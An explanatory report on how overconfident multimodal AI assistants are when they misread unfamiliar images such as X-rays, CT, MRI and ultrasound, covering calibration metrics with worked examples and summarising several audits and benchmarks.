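# Overconfidence of Multimodal Assistants on Unfamiliar Images

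## What does it mean for a multimodal assistant to be overconfident about an image?

A multimodal assistant is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Early examples include OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini and the open-source LLaVA. People show newer assistants holiday photos as well as chest X-rays, satellite images and plots from scientific papers. Researchers test these models mostly by visual question answering, in which the model answers questions about an image. When asked, the model also states its confidence in an answer, such as "pneumonia, 90%". A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Researchers usually measure this with the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over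 a set of answers.

Overconfidence in this sense is a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer given with 90% confidence is weak evidence of it, since a perfectly calibrated assistant gets one in ten such answers wrong, and a wrong answer with no recorded confidence is no evidence at all. Many studies of how these models read unusual images measured only accuracy, so they bear on the question only indirectly. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the practical risk with a model that assigns 90% confidence to a wrong diagnosis, which may lead a clinician to skip laboratory tests or delay the right treatment.

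### How an image reaches the language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it holds each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A picture has to become vectors of the same kind before the model can use it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, arranged this for LLaVA in a way that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats as the minimal template for such systems. A vision encoder, in this case a network called CLIP that learned from web images and their captions, cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and computes a vector Z for each. A projection then multiplies those vectors by a trained matrix W:

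H = W · Z

The result H has the same length as a word vector. LLaVA places these "visual tokens" in the language model's input beside the words of the question, and the model then processes them like any other token. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba.

The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the output layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer of L tokens is the product

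p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

in which every factor also depends on the image and the question.

Much detail can be lost before an image reaches the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patch vectors, then averages these into 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels, and a hairline fracture, or a parked car in an aerial photograph, may fill only a corner of it. The original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 × 448 pixels, but later versions dropped the fixed size and let the number of visual tokens grow with the image, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the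 language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes how even Qwen3.5, which Alibaba trained on text and images together from the start, keeps an encoder that inserts visual tokens into the text stream.

None of these published designs includes a component that estimates how familiar an image is. Any confidence the assistant shows must therefore come from the language model, whose output depends on the question and the model's general knowledge as well as the image.

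### What makes an image unfamiliar

The encoder and the projection learn mostly from examples taken from the web. Liu and colleagues aligned LLaVA's projection on 595,000 captioned web images, then tuned the projection and the language model on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those exercises from captions and object coordinates. CT slices and radar images are rare in such material. In the rest of this report, an out-of-domain image is an image of a kind that is rare in the model's training data compared with everyday photographs.

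In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted how often each appeared in both image and caption in several web collections. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators. Performance rose linearly as the count rose exponentially, so each equal gain in performance required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. Most concepts had few examples. To check whether near-copies of the test images in the training data explained the trend, they removed the 50 million training images closest to the tests, and the trend persisted. For CLIP, they measured recognition and retrieval but not confidence, and they did not test full assistants. The result explains why a model with a CLIP-type encoder should misread rare kinds of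 image more often, but it does not show whether the model also becomes less confident on them.

A count on a sliding scale gives no natural line between in-domain and out-of-domain, and intuition is a poor guide to where to draw one. Much of CLIP's skill with drawings and other renditions came from ordinary learning from examples, though researchers long took it as proof that CLIP generalised beyond photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) estimates that renditions make up roughly 8 to 14% of a random sample from a 200-million-image web collection. CLIP models trained only on natural images were far less accurate on renditions. This result, too, is about accuracy, not confidence.

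Outsiders can rarely run such a check on current assistants, because developers do not publish the training data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives more detail than most. It lists web image–text pairs, entities from more than a dozen categories such as animals, landmarks and food, three million PDFs from a public web crawl, four million internal documents and six million captions for synthetic scientific diagrams. It also describes how the team searched for sparse regions of the data and filled them in. Geometry diagrams are therefore much less unfamiliar to Qwen3-VL than they were to LLaVA. But the report gives only categories and totals, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular scan was in the internal sets.

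A second problem is that a test image of a rare kind may still have been in the model's training data. VQA-RAD, a widely used set of questions about radiology images, has been public since 2018, so a model trained on web data may have been trained on its images and answers. Conversely, a private snapshot of Mount Fuji is new to every model, but its subject is very common. Researchers who call their test images out-of-domain are therefore usually making an informed guess about training data they have not seen.

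### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for the probability that its answer is right. This is called stated or verbalized confidence. It adds only a few words of output and works on any model that can chat. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, note that this matters most for closed models that return only text. However, the stated probability is itself generated text. Byun and colleagues point out that it has no theoretical guarantee and may reflect how well the model follows instructions as much as how uncertain it is. It also changes with the wording of the prompt.

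Token-level confidence is the probability that the output layer gives to the words of an answer, or to the option letter in a multiple-choice question. The model already computes it, and it is finer-grained than a stated percentage. For free-form answers, researchers must choose how to combine the token probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.72, but products shrink as answers grow longer, so many researchers use the length-normalised value, here 0.85. Both figures also depend on wording as well as on the image. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, warn that a low token probability may reflect various properties of language. For example, "left lung" and "the lung on the left" mean the same thing, but the probability is split between them. In some models the values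 are also so close to 1 that they hardly vary. The method can't be used on closed models whose interface withholds the probabilities. Geng and colleagues describe a workaround that uses an open model's probabilities for the same question, on the unproven assumption that the two models are alike.

Sampling-based confidence is the share of a model's answers that agree in meaning when it is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Byun and colleagues used 20 answers per question, which takes about twenty times as much computation as generating one answer and measures confidence in steps of five percentage points. Open-ended answers need a further procedure to group those that mean the same. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works on closed models. It measures consistency, so a model that misreads a shadow as a tumour in all 20 answers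 scores 100%.

These are three different quantities. A finding of overconfidence by one of them does not carry over to the others without a fresh measurement.

### Scoring the confidence

The most common score is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy. Confidence is a continuous quantity, so one first sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten of equal width, and then computes

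ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | acc_b − conf_b |

where N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin.

For example, a model might assign 95% confidence to 60 of its 100 answers and 70% to the other 40. If it gets 36 of the first group and 26 of the second right, its accuracy is 60% and 65%, respectively. The distances between confidence and accuracy are then 0.35 and 0.05, and their weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.23. Mean confidence is 85% and overall accuracy is 62%, so the overconfidence gap is also 23 points.

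Users need to know whether a model's more confident answers are more likely to be right, which ECE does not measure. Geng and colleagues distinguish absolute confidence, which should equal the probability of being right, from relative confidence, which should rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures relative confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average. The example has 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, which make 2,356 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 504 pairs, and the two tie in 1,228. The AUROC is (504 + 1,228/2) / 2,356, or 0.47, which means this model's confidence is slightly worse than chance at indicating which answers to trust.

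High-confidence errors are wrong answers given with confidence above a set threshold. With the threshold at 80%, the example has 24 of them, close to two thirds of all its mistakes. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It penalises both bad calibration and bad ranking, and lower is better. The example scores 0.31, while a model that gave 50% confidence to every answer would score 0.25.

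Two more imaginary models illustrate how much these scores can differ. Both get the same 62 questions right, but one assigns 62% confidence to every answer, while the other assigns 95% to each right answer and 85% to each wrong one.

| Confidence pattern | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Errors above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 answers, 70% on 40 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24 |
| 62% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 |
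| 95% if right, 85% if wrong | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 38 |

The model that always writes 62% has a perfect ECE and the best Brier score of the three, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers a person should check. With the model that has the worst ECE, a user who learned to discard every answer below 90% confidence would keep all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

Real assistants come close to the useless case. Byun and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of three mid-sized models on closed medical questions, using a correction fitted on labelled examples. Average ECE fell from 0.243 to 0.038, but the AUROCs did not change, remaining between 0.52 and 0.60. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a confidence score is useful. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), on medical assistants, follows the safer practice of reporting accuracy, AUROC,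 ECE and the Brier score together. AUROC can also vary considerably with the choice of confidence measure. On Byun and colleagues' open-ended questions, agreement between repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for InternVL3-8B (AUROC 0.76 against 0.61), but worse for Qwen3-VL-8B (0.64 against 0.71).

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on where the bins lie. A badly overconfident model puts nearly all its answers in the top one or two bins, which leaves too few in the others for a reliable estimate. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) instead uses equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, and Byun and colleagues made it their main measure for this reason. The two measures can differ a lot. For the same recalibrated scores, Byun and colleagues report an ECE of 0.038 and an ACE of 0.109.

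Equal-mass bins don't fully solve the problem either. Stated confidences tend to be round numbers, so many answers tie, and the calibration error depends on which tied answers go in which bin. In the example of 100 answers, ten bins of ten give an ACE of 0.23 if the right answers are spread evenly and 0.38 if they come first in the list, even though the model and its answers are the same. Small differences in calibration error between two studies with different binning therefore mean very little.

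### An early test on difficult photographs

In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) report one of the first measurements of this kind on commercial assistants. In December 2023, they put 42 questions about 39 photographs from Japan to GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. The questions were about how many sushi pieces, lamps or shrine gates were in view, where the photo was taken, or what a dish was. They added "please rate your confidence in your answer between 0 and 100%" to each question, along with a format for the reply. They asked each question once, and opened a fresh chat for every GPT-4V question so that one picture could not give away the answer to the next.

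The questions are deliberately hard, and some are trick questions. One asks how many babies are in a picture that contains none. For a picture of five octopuses, GPT-4V answered one and Gemini answered two, both at 100% confidence. For a flock of birds too large to count, Gemini answered 100 at 80% confidence. GPT-4V declined to give a number and reported 0% confidence, which the authors count as perfect calibration.

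| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | 50.0% | 88.4% | 38.4 |
| GPT-4V | 51.2% | 62.6% | 11.3 |

Gemini's ECE equals its overconfidence gap, 88.4 − 50.0 = 38.4. The two are equal only if no bin is underconfident. ECE ignores the sign of the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, whereas overconfident and underconfident bins partly cancel in the gap, so ECE can exceed the gap but never fall below it. (In the imaginary model with 95% confidence on right answers and 85% on wrong ones, ECE is 0.35 and the gap is 0.29.) Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also report a signed version, the net calibration error, which takes accuracy minus confidence in each bin. Gemini's is −38.4, the exact negative of its ECE, so Gemini was not underconfident in any bin. Their printed formula for ECE divides by the number of bins instead of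 the number of answers. With ten bins and 42 answers, that would give an impossible 161 points, so the error is only in the printed formula.

With only 42 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Gemini's confidence of 88.4% is far outside that margin, but GPT-4V's 62.6% is within it, so GPT-4V's overconfidence in this test could be chance. The choice of questions also widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. For seven questions, the answer key gives no definite number and lists 0% confidence as the ideal reply. A model that gave 88% confidence on all seven would get about 15 points of its gap from them. Even so, Gemini is more than 20 points overconfident on the other 35 questions.

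In a side experiment, two models were asked for 95% confidence intervals on six counting questions. The paper includes ten of the intervals, five from each model, and none contains the correct number. For example, GPT-4V gave an interval of 155 to 159 for 201 pieces of sushi. The paper describes this experiment as a proof of concept.

The photographs came from a private collection, so neither model had trained on them, but their subjects were food, crowds, Tokyo Tower and Mount Fuji. By the definition above, most are hard questions about an ordinary kind of image, and Gemini's result shows that an assistant could be badly overconfident without being shown an unusual scan or a satellite image. Both models have since been superseded, and later ones differ widely in calibration. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult picture questions from many academic disciplines, Xuan and colleagues measured an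 ECE for stated confidence of 0.321 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.047 for its o3.

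## How confident are they when they misread X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound?

Open models tested on radiology images are usually much more confident than their accuracy warrants. In a 2026 audit, six assistants stated a mean confidence of 82% to 97%, depending on the model, when they misread brain MRI. Leading commercial assistants did better on a set of ultrasound cases but still gave many wrong answers with high confidence. Scans are out-of-domain images for general-purpose assistants, but many of the scans in these tests have been public for years, so the results may overstate the models' accuracy.

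### Basic questions about scans

Byun and colleagues tested eight open models on 2,012 questions about 799 images from three public collections: VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. The questions ask what kind of scan an image is, which plane and organ it shows, and whether anything is abnormal. Most of them are easy for a radiologist. A third of the questions (670) need only a yes or no, and the other 1,342 are open-ended. Two of the three collections contain only X-rays, CT and MRI, so other kinds of scan have little effect on the result.

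The confidence in the table is calculated from 20 sampled answers to each question, not from a percentage the model stated. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap, in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 | 0.612 |
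| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 | 0.601 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 | 0.752 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 | 0.730 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 | 0.714 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 | 0.670 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 | 0.632 |

All eight models were overconfident, with average confidence 19 to 34 points above accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B repeated its most common answer about 95% of the time on average, but that answer was right for only about 60% of questions. Each model's expected calibration error (ECE) was within two points of its gap between confidence and accuracy (0.340 against 0.338 for Qwen3-VL-8B), so the models were underconfident at almost no confidence level. With about 2,000 questions, chance could explain two or three points of these gaps, but not 20.

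Strict grading could explain a little more of the overconfidence. Byun and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, decide whether each open-ended answer meant the same as the reference answer. They compared it with two larger judges on 500 examples. A human expert reviewed all 55 examples on which the three judges disagreed and 70 on which they agreed. The expert found that the small judge had wrongly rejected 19 answers and wrongly accepted 6. A net 13 wrong rejections in 500 examples would lower measured accuracy by roughly three points, which is small compared with the gaps on open-ended questions.

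### Model size and open-ended questions

Larger models were not better calibrated. Qwen3-VL-32B was nine points more accurate than the 2B version, but its confidence rose by about as much, so the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed at 30 points. Byun and colleagues made 15 comparisons between neighbouring sizes in the same family, some on yes/no questions, some on open-ended questions and some on both together. Adaptive calibration error fell in eight comparisons and rose in seven, with an average rise of 0.012.

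In all three families, AUROC fell with each increase in model size, so the larger models' agreement with themselves was a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. A hospital that replaced Qwen3-VL-2B with the 32B version would get more right answers but find it a little harder to pick out the wrong ones.

The largest model in these comparisons has 38 billion parameters. InternVL3-38B was unexpectedly less accurate overall than InternVL3-8B, mainly because it got only 17% of the open-ended VQA-Med-2019 questions right, against 42% for the smaller model. The two were level on VQA-RAD. The larger model's low score on VQA-Med-2019 may reflect how it worded its answers as much as how well it read the scans. The Qwen3-VL results are a cleaner test of the effect of size, and the gap changed little between those models.

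The type of question mattered more than the size of the model. All eight models had a wider gap on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions:

| Model | Gap on yes/no questions | Gap on open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 21.2 | 34.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 12.8 | 22.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 6.7 | 29.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.6 | 25.6 |

Byun and colleagues attribute this to the fixed choice of answers, which limits what the model can output. Chance also contributes, because a guess on a yes/no question is right about half the time. A model that guesses with total confidence therefore has a gap of about 50 points between its confidence and its accuracy. On an open-ended question, its accuracy can fall close to zero, which widens the gap to nearly 100 points.

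A well-calibrated model would be less confident on harder questions, and the model families differed in how much their confidence fell. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 24 points lower on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions, but its confidence was less than 6 points lower. InternVL3-8B's accuracy fell by about the same amount, and its confidence fell by 15 points.

The most extreme case is Qwen3-VL-32B on the 355 yes/no questions from SLAKE. Its mean confidence was 100.0% and its AUROC was 0.500, so it gave the same answer all 20 times to practically every question. It was right on 80% of them, and asking it again would reveal almost none of its mistakes.

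Stated confidence was no more reliable on the same questions. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average expected calibration error (ECE) on open-ended questions was 0.42 for stated confidence and 0.30 for confidence based on agreement between answers. Qwen3-VL-8B was an exception, with a slightly lower ECE for stated confidence. Recalibration on labelled examples helped consistently, but changes to the prompt did not.

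### Near-certain errors on brain MRI

*Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) measured the confidence that six open models stated, which is what a user of an assistant would see. It tested them on 4,102 images. Of these, 1,350 were brain MRI slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 were slices from 100 healthy volunteers. The other 70 were controls that showed no brain, such as ordinary photographs and random noise.

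The researchers labelled the images without new work by radiologists. Each MRI scan's metadata names its sequence, meaning the scanner settings that determine which tissues look bright. The researchers knew the plane of each slice because they had cut the slices from the three-dimensional scans themselves. For tumours, they used existing masks in which experts had outlined the abnormal tissue point by point. They counted a slice as showing a tumour if the mask covered at least 25 points on that slice, and used the centre of the outlined area to determine whether the tumour was on the left or the right.

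Each slice needs its own label because some slices from a tumour patient contain no tumour. With one label for the whole patient, a correct answer of "no tumour" for such a slice would count as an error. However, a tumour of 25 points covers an area of only about 5 by 5, and no radiologist checked whether a person could see one that small on the slice. Some of the errors on tumour questions may therefore be excusable.

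The assistants answered five multiple-choice questions about each slice: which sequence it was, which plane, whether it showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and on which side. They had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The researchers counted an error as high-confidence if the stated confidence was 80 or more. The last column of the table is the share of all answers that were high-confidence errors, divided by the share that were wrong. For Gemma-4-12B, that is 0.330 / (1 − 0.670) = 1.00.

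| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong | High-confidence errors, share of all answers | Share of errors stated at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 0.361 | 84.4% | 35.7% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 0.272 | 81.9% | 36.0% | 82% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 0.361 | 91.7% | 42.6% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 0.404 | 92.2% | 46.2% | 99% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 0.381 | 94.9% | 42.8% | practically all |
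| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 0.307 | 96.8% | 33.0% | practically all |

If a clinic had a person check every answer given with less than 80% confidence, it would catch almost none of Gemma-4-12B's errors and about a quarter of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's.

A higher threshold would not help much, because right answers carried almost the same confidence as wrong ones. The published figures put a limit on the difference. The overconfidence gap can never exceed ECE, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. For Gemma-4-12B this gives

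mean confidence ≤ 0.670 + 0.307 = 0.977

Mean confidence is also a weighted average of the confidence on right answers, c, and on wrong ones:

0.670 · c + 0.330 · 0.968 ≤ 0.977, so c ≤ 0.981

The model's mean confidence was therefore at most about 98% for its right answers, compared with 97% for its wrong ones. By the same calculation, the difference was at most half a percentage point for MedGemma-4B and at most six points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the highest limit among the six models.

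The six assistants' Brier scores range from 0.311 to 0.405, all worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time.

### Tasks the assistants could not do

The pooled accuracy hides large differences between the five tasks. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues compare the tasks by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each possible correct answer. They needed it because 79% of the slices labelled for the presence or absence of a tumour show none, so an assistant that always answered "no" would be right 79% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

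| Task | Balanced accuracy from guessing | Balanced accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a brain MRI? | 0.50 | 0.91 to 0.99; MedGemma-4B 0.66 |
| Which plane? | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.48; Gemma-4-12B 0.74 |
| Is a tumour visible? | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Which side is it on? | 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

None of the six models could reliably tell which side a tumour was on. They chose between left, right, both sides and no lesion, and all scored close to chance. The convention for left and right may have lowered their scores somewhat. Radiologists usually view a brain slice as if from the patient's feet, so the patient's left is on the right of the picture, but the audit's labels follow the coordinates of the displayed slice. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues call this task an exploratory stress test.

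The reported confidence figures cover only all five tasks together. But if right answers, which come disproportionately from the easy tasks, have only slightly higher confidence than wrong ones, the assistants can't have been much less confident on the tasks where they were guessing. This is a more serious fault than high average confidence. If an assistant were 97% confident that it was looking at a brain and 40% confident about the side, its user would at least know which answer to check.

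Gemma-4-12B was the newest and most accurate of the six, and it had the highest confidence when wrong. Unlike the others, it has no separate vision encoder and projects image patches directly into the language model. The researchers therefore conclude only that higher accuracy did not bring safer confidence in this test. They do not conclude that newer or larger models become more overconfident.

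Five of the six assistants also answered every multiple-choice question that could be graded, and Gemma-4-12B answered 99.6%. On the 70 control images, where declining is the right response, the share they declined ranged from 37% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 75% for Gemma-4-12B. In a separate round of open-ended questions, the assistants reported tumours or other findings that the labels did not support in 3% to 13% of cases. Gemma-4-12B was near the top of that range, at 12.7%, even though it had declined most often on the control images.

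A single slice is a hard test because a radiologist would normally scroll through the whole scan and compare several sequences. More context might have made the assistants more accurate. The missing context excuses some of their errors, but a calibrated assistant would still report low confidence when one slice is not enough. The scans are also public, and the models may have trained on some of them.

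### What medical training changed

Comparing two models in the audit gives a rough test of whether medical training helps. MedGemma-4B has the same language backbone as Gemma-3-4B, but Google trained its vision encoder further on medical images and their descriptions.

The medical version detected tumours better than the base model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.58 against 0.46, where guessing would give 0.50. It was worse at recognising the plane, and much worse at telling brain scans from other images because it accepted too many of the controls as brain MRI. Its rate of appropriate refusals on the controls was 50%, compared with 74% for the base model.

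Its calibration hardly improved. ECE fell from 0.404 to 0.381 while accuracy rose by four points, and mean confidence on wrong answers rose from 92.2% to 94.9%. This comparison covers one pair of small models, so it doesn't show whether medical training makes overconfidence worse in general. Du and colleagues (2025), cited by Byun and colleagues, found that training on radiology data improved accuracy but often worsened calibration. A label such as "medical" is weak evidence that an assistant's confidence is more trustworthy.

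### Commercial assistants on ultrasound cases

Open models of this size are much weaker than the assistants most people use. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial assistants: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o. They used 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Every case included ultrasound, and some added CT, MRI or other images, with a median of four images per case. The assistants also received the patient's age, sex and main complaint or medical history, and chose from five diagnoses.

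Each assistant answered each case 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The corrected journal version of the study compares several ways of turning these replies into one confidence score. The table gives three of them: the confidence stated with the first answer, the share of the 20 answers that agreed, and that share multiplied by the mean confidence stated with those answers. Each cell lists ECE first, then AUROC.

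| Model | Accuracy of first answer | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 / 0.532 | 0.168 / 0.790 | 0.122 / 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 / 0.719 | 0.206 / 0.740 | 0.098 / 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.340 / 0.706 | 0.304 / 0.668 | 0.192 / 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.468 / 0.597 | 0.413 / 0.577 | 0.356 / 0.629 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored above 59%, the median accuracy of people who took the same quizzes, mainly radiologists and trainees. Han and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, but they publish ECE, not the overconfidence gap. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an upper limit on mean stated confidence, as it did for the brain MRI models. For first answers, this limit is about 95% for Gemini 3 Pro, 85% for GPT-5, 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90% for GPT-4o. If none of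 the bins was underconfident, GPT-4o's mean stated confidence was about 90%, while its accuracy was 44%.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, but its stated confidence was nearly useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.532. Agreement between its answers when it was asked the same question several times was a much better guide, with an AUROC of 0.790, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

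Neither agreement nor stated confidence was clearly better for the other three models. Agreement had a slightly higher AUROC than stated confidence for GPT-5 and a slightly lower one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both differences were well within the margin of error. Neither measure worked reliably for GPT-4o. Agreement had a lower ECE for three of the four models and a higher one for GPT-5, but with 94 cases these differences are also too small to trust.

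Han and colleagues make a stronger case for consistency, partly because they also tried a score based on entropy. It takes into account how all 20 answers are spread over the five options:

R = 1 − H / log₂ 5, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i. R is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they are spread evenly. R had a lower ECE than simple agreement for all four models, with values of 0.119 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.140 for GPT-5. However, R is not an estimate of the probability of being right. If 18 of 20 answers agree and the other two choose the same alternative, agreement is 90% but R is 0.80. In an overconfident model, any score that lowers confidence in this way will tend to reduce ECE, whether or not it identifies the wrong answers.

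The same objection applies to the combined score. If 12 of 20 answers agree and their mean stated confidence is 80%, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. The product of two numbers below 1 is smaller than either, so some of the improvement in ECE is automatic. Lowering the scores doesn't by itself improve AUROC, and the combined score had the highest AUROC for three of the four models. But Han and colleagues devised it after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

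When Gemini 3 Pro was wrong, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer, and taking a majority vote over 20 answers did not raise its accuracy. Repetition is also slow, since GPT-5 took about 71 seconds per answer on average and almost half an hour for 20.

The quizzes have been online for anywhere from a few months to 25 years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Han and colleagues compared 72 cases published before February 2025 with 22 later ones and found no significant difference in accuracy. With so few later cases, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

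### Comparison with radiologists

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of frontier assistants on difficult scans, because its images are not public. It has 50 cases, deliberately chosen to be hard, that a specialist can diagnose from a single image: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Four radiologists, four trainees and five assistants each gave one diagnosis per case, with half a point for a partly correct answer. The assistants ran in their reasoning modes, and each had three attempts.

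The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, OpenAI's o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. GPT-5's score barely changed with more reasoning effort, from 25% at the lowest setting to 26% at the highest.

These figures measure only accuracy. The first version of the test did not measure confidence, and its prompt told the assistants to leave out any statement of uncertainty.

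Datta and colleagues also examined the reasoning that the assistants wrote before answering and sorted the errors into types. Their examples come from GPT-5.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing a visible finding | It overlooked a ureterocele, a swelling at the lower end of the ureter |
| Reporting a finding that is not there | In the same image, it described multiple cysts in normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
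| Putting a finding in the wrong place | It saw a cyst in the chest but did not locate it in the right atrium of the heart |
| Misinterpreting a finding | It noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder, not a dislocation of the joint above it |
| Stopping too early | It settled on one disease of the brainstem from a single sign and missed Joubert syndrome |
| Contradicting its own findings | It described over-inflated lungs, then called the chest X-ray normal |

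The first three are errors of perception, the next two are errors of interpretation, and the last is an error of communication. The paper also describes four patterns that it compares to human biases, such as sticking to a first guess or favouring common diagnoses. For example, GPT-5 tended to diagnose pneumonia or pulmonary embolism in chest images that showed much rarer conditions.

The type of error matters for confidence because readers can detect some types, but not others, from the model's reasoning alone. If a model describes over-inflated lungs and then reports a normal chest, a reader can spot the contradiction. But when it describes cysts in a normal kidney, the diagnosis fits the description, and only someone who looks at the scan can find the mistake. Datta and colleagues call this second kind of error confident, referring to how the text reads and not to a measured probability.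 They don't report how often each type occurred.

Scores on the test rose quickly. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (November 2025) that Google's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 51%, above the trainees' 45%. But the trainees' score is doubtful. The original paper also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average 56% when weighted by the number of cases. If those figures are right, Gemini 3 Pro was still slightly behind the trainees.

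The second version of the test, released in 2026, does measure confidence. It has 200 cases and covers 16 assistants, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Muse Spark 1.1, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The assistants rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and can also answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. An assistant that always claimed full confidence would have to get more than half the cases right to score above zero.

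The human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best assistant, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Several leading commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses. Open models and those built for medicine did worse, because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Similarly, in the brain MRI audit, MedGemma-4B answered every question and rarely expressed doubt. Because a rating from 0 to 4 is not a probability, these results do not give an overconfidence gap or an ECE to compare with the earlier studies.

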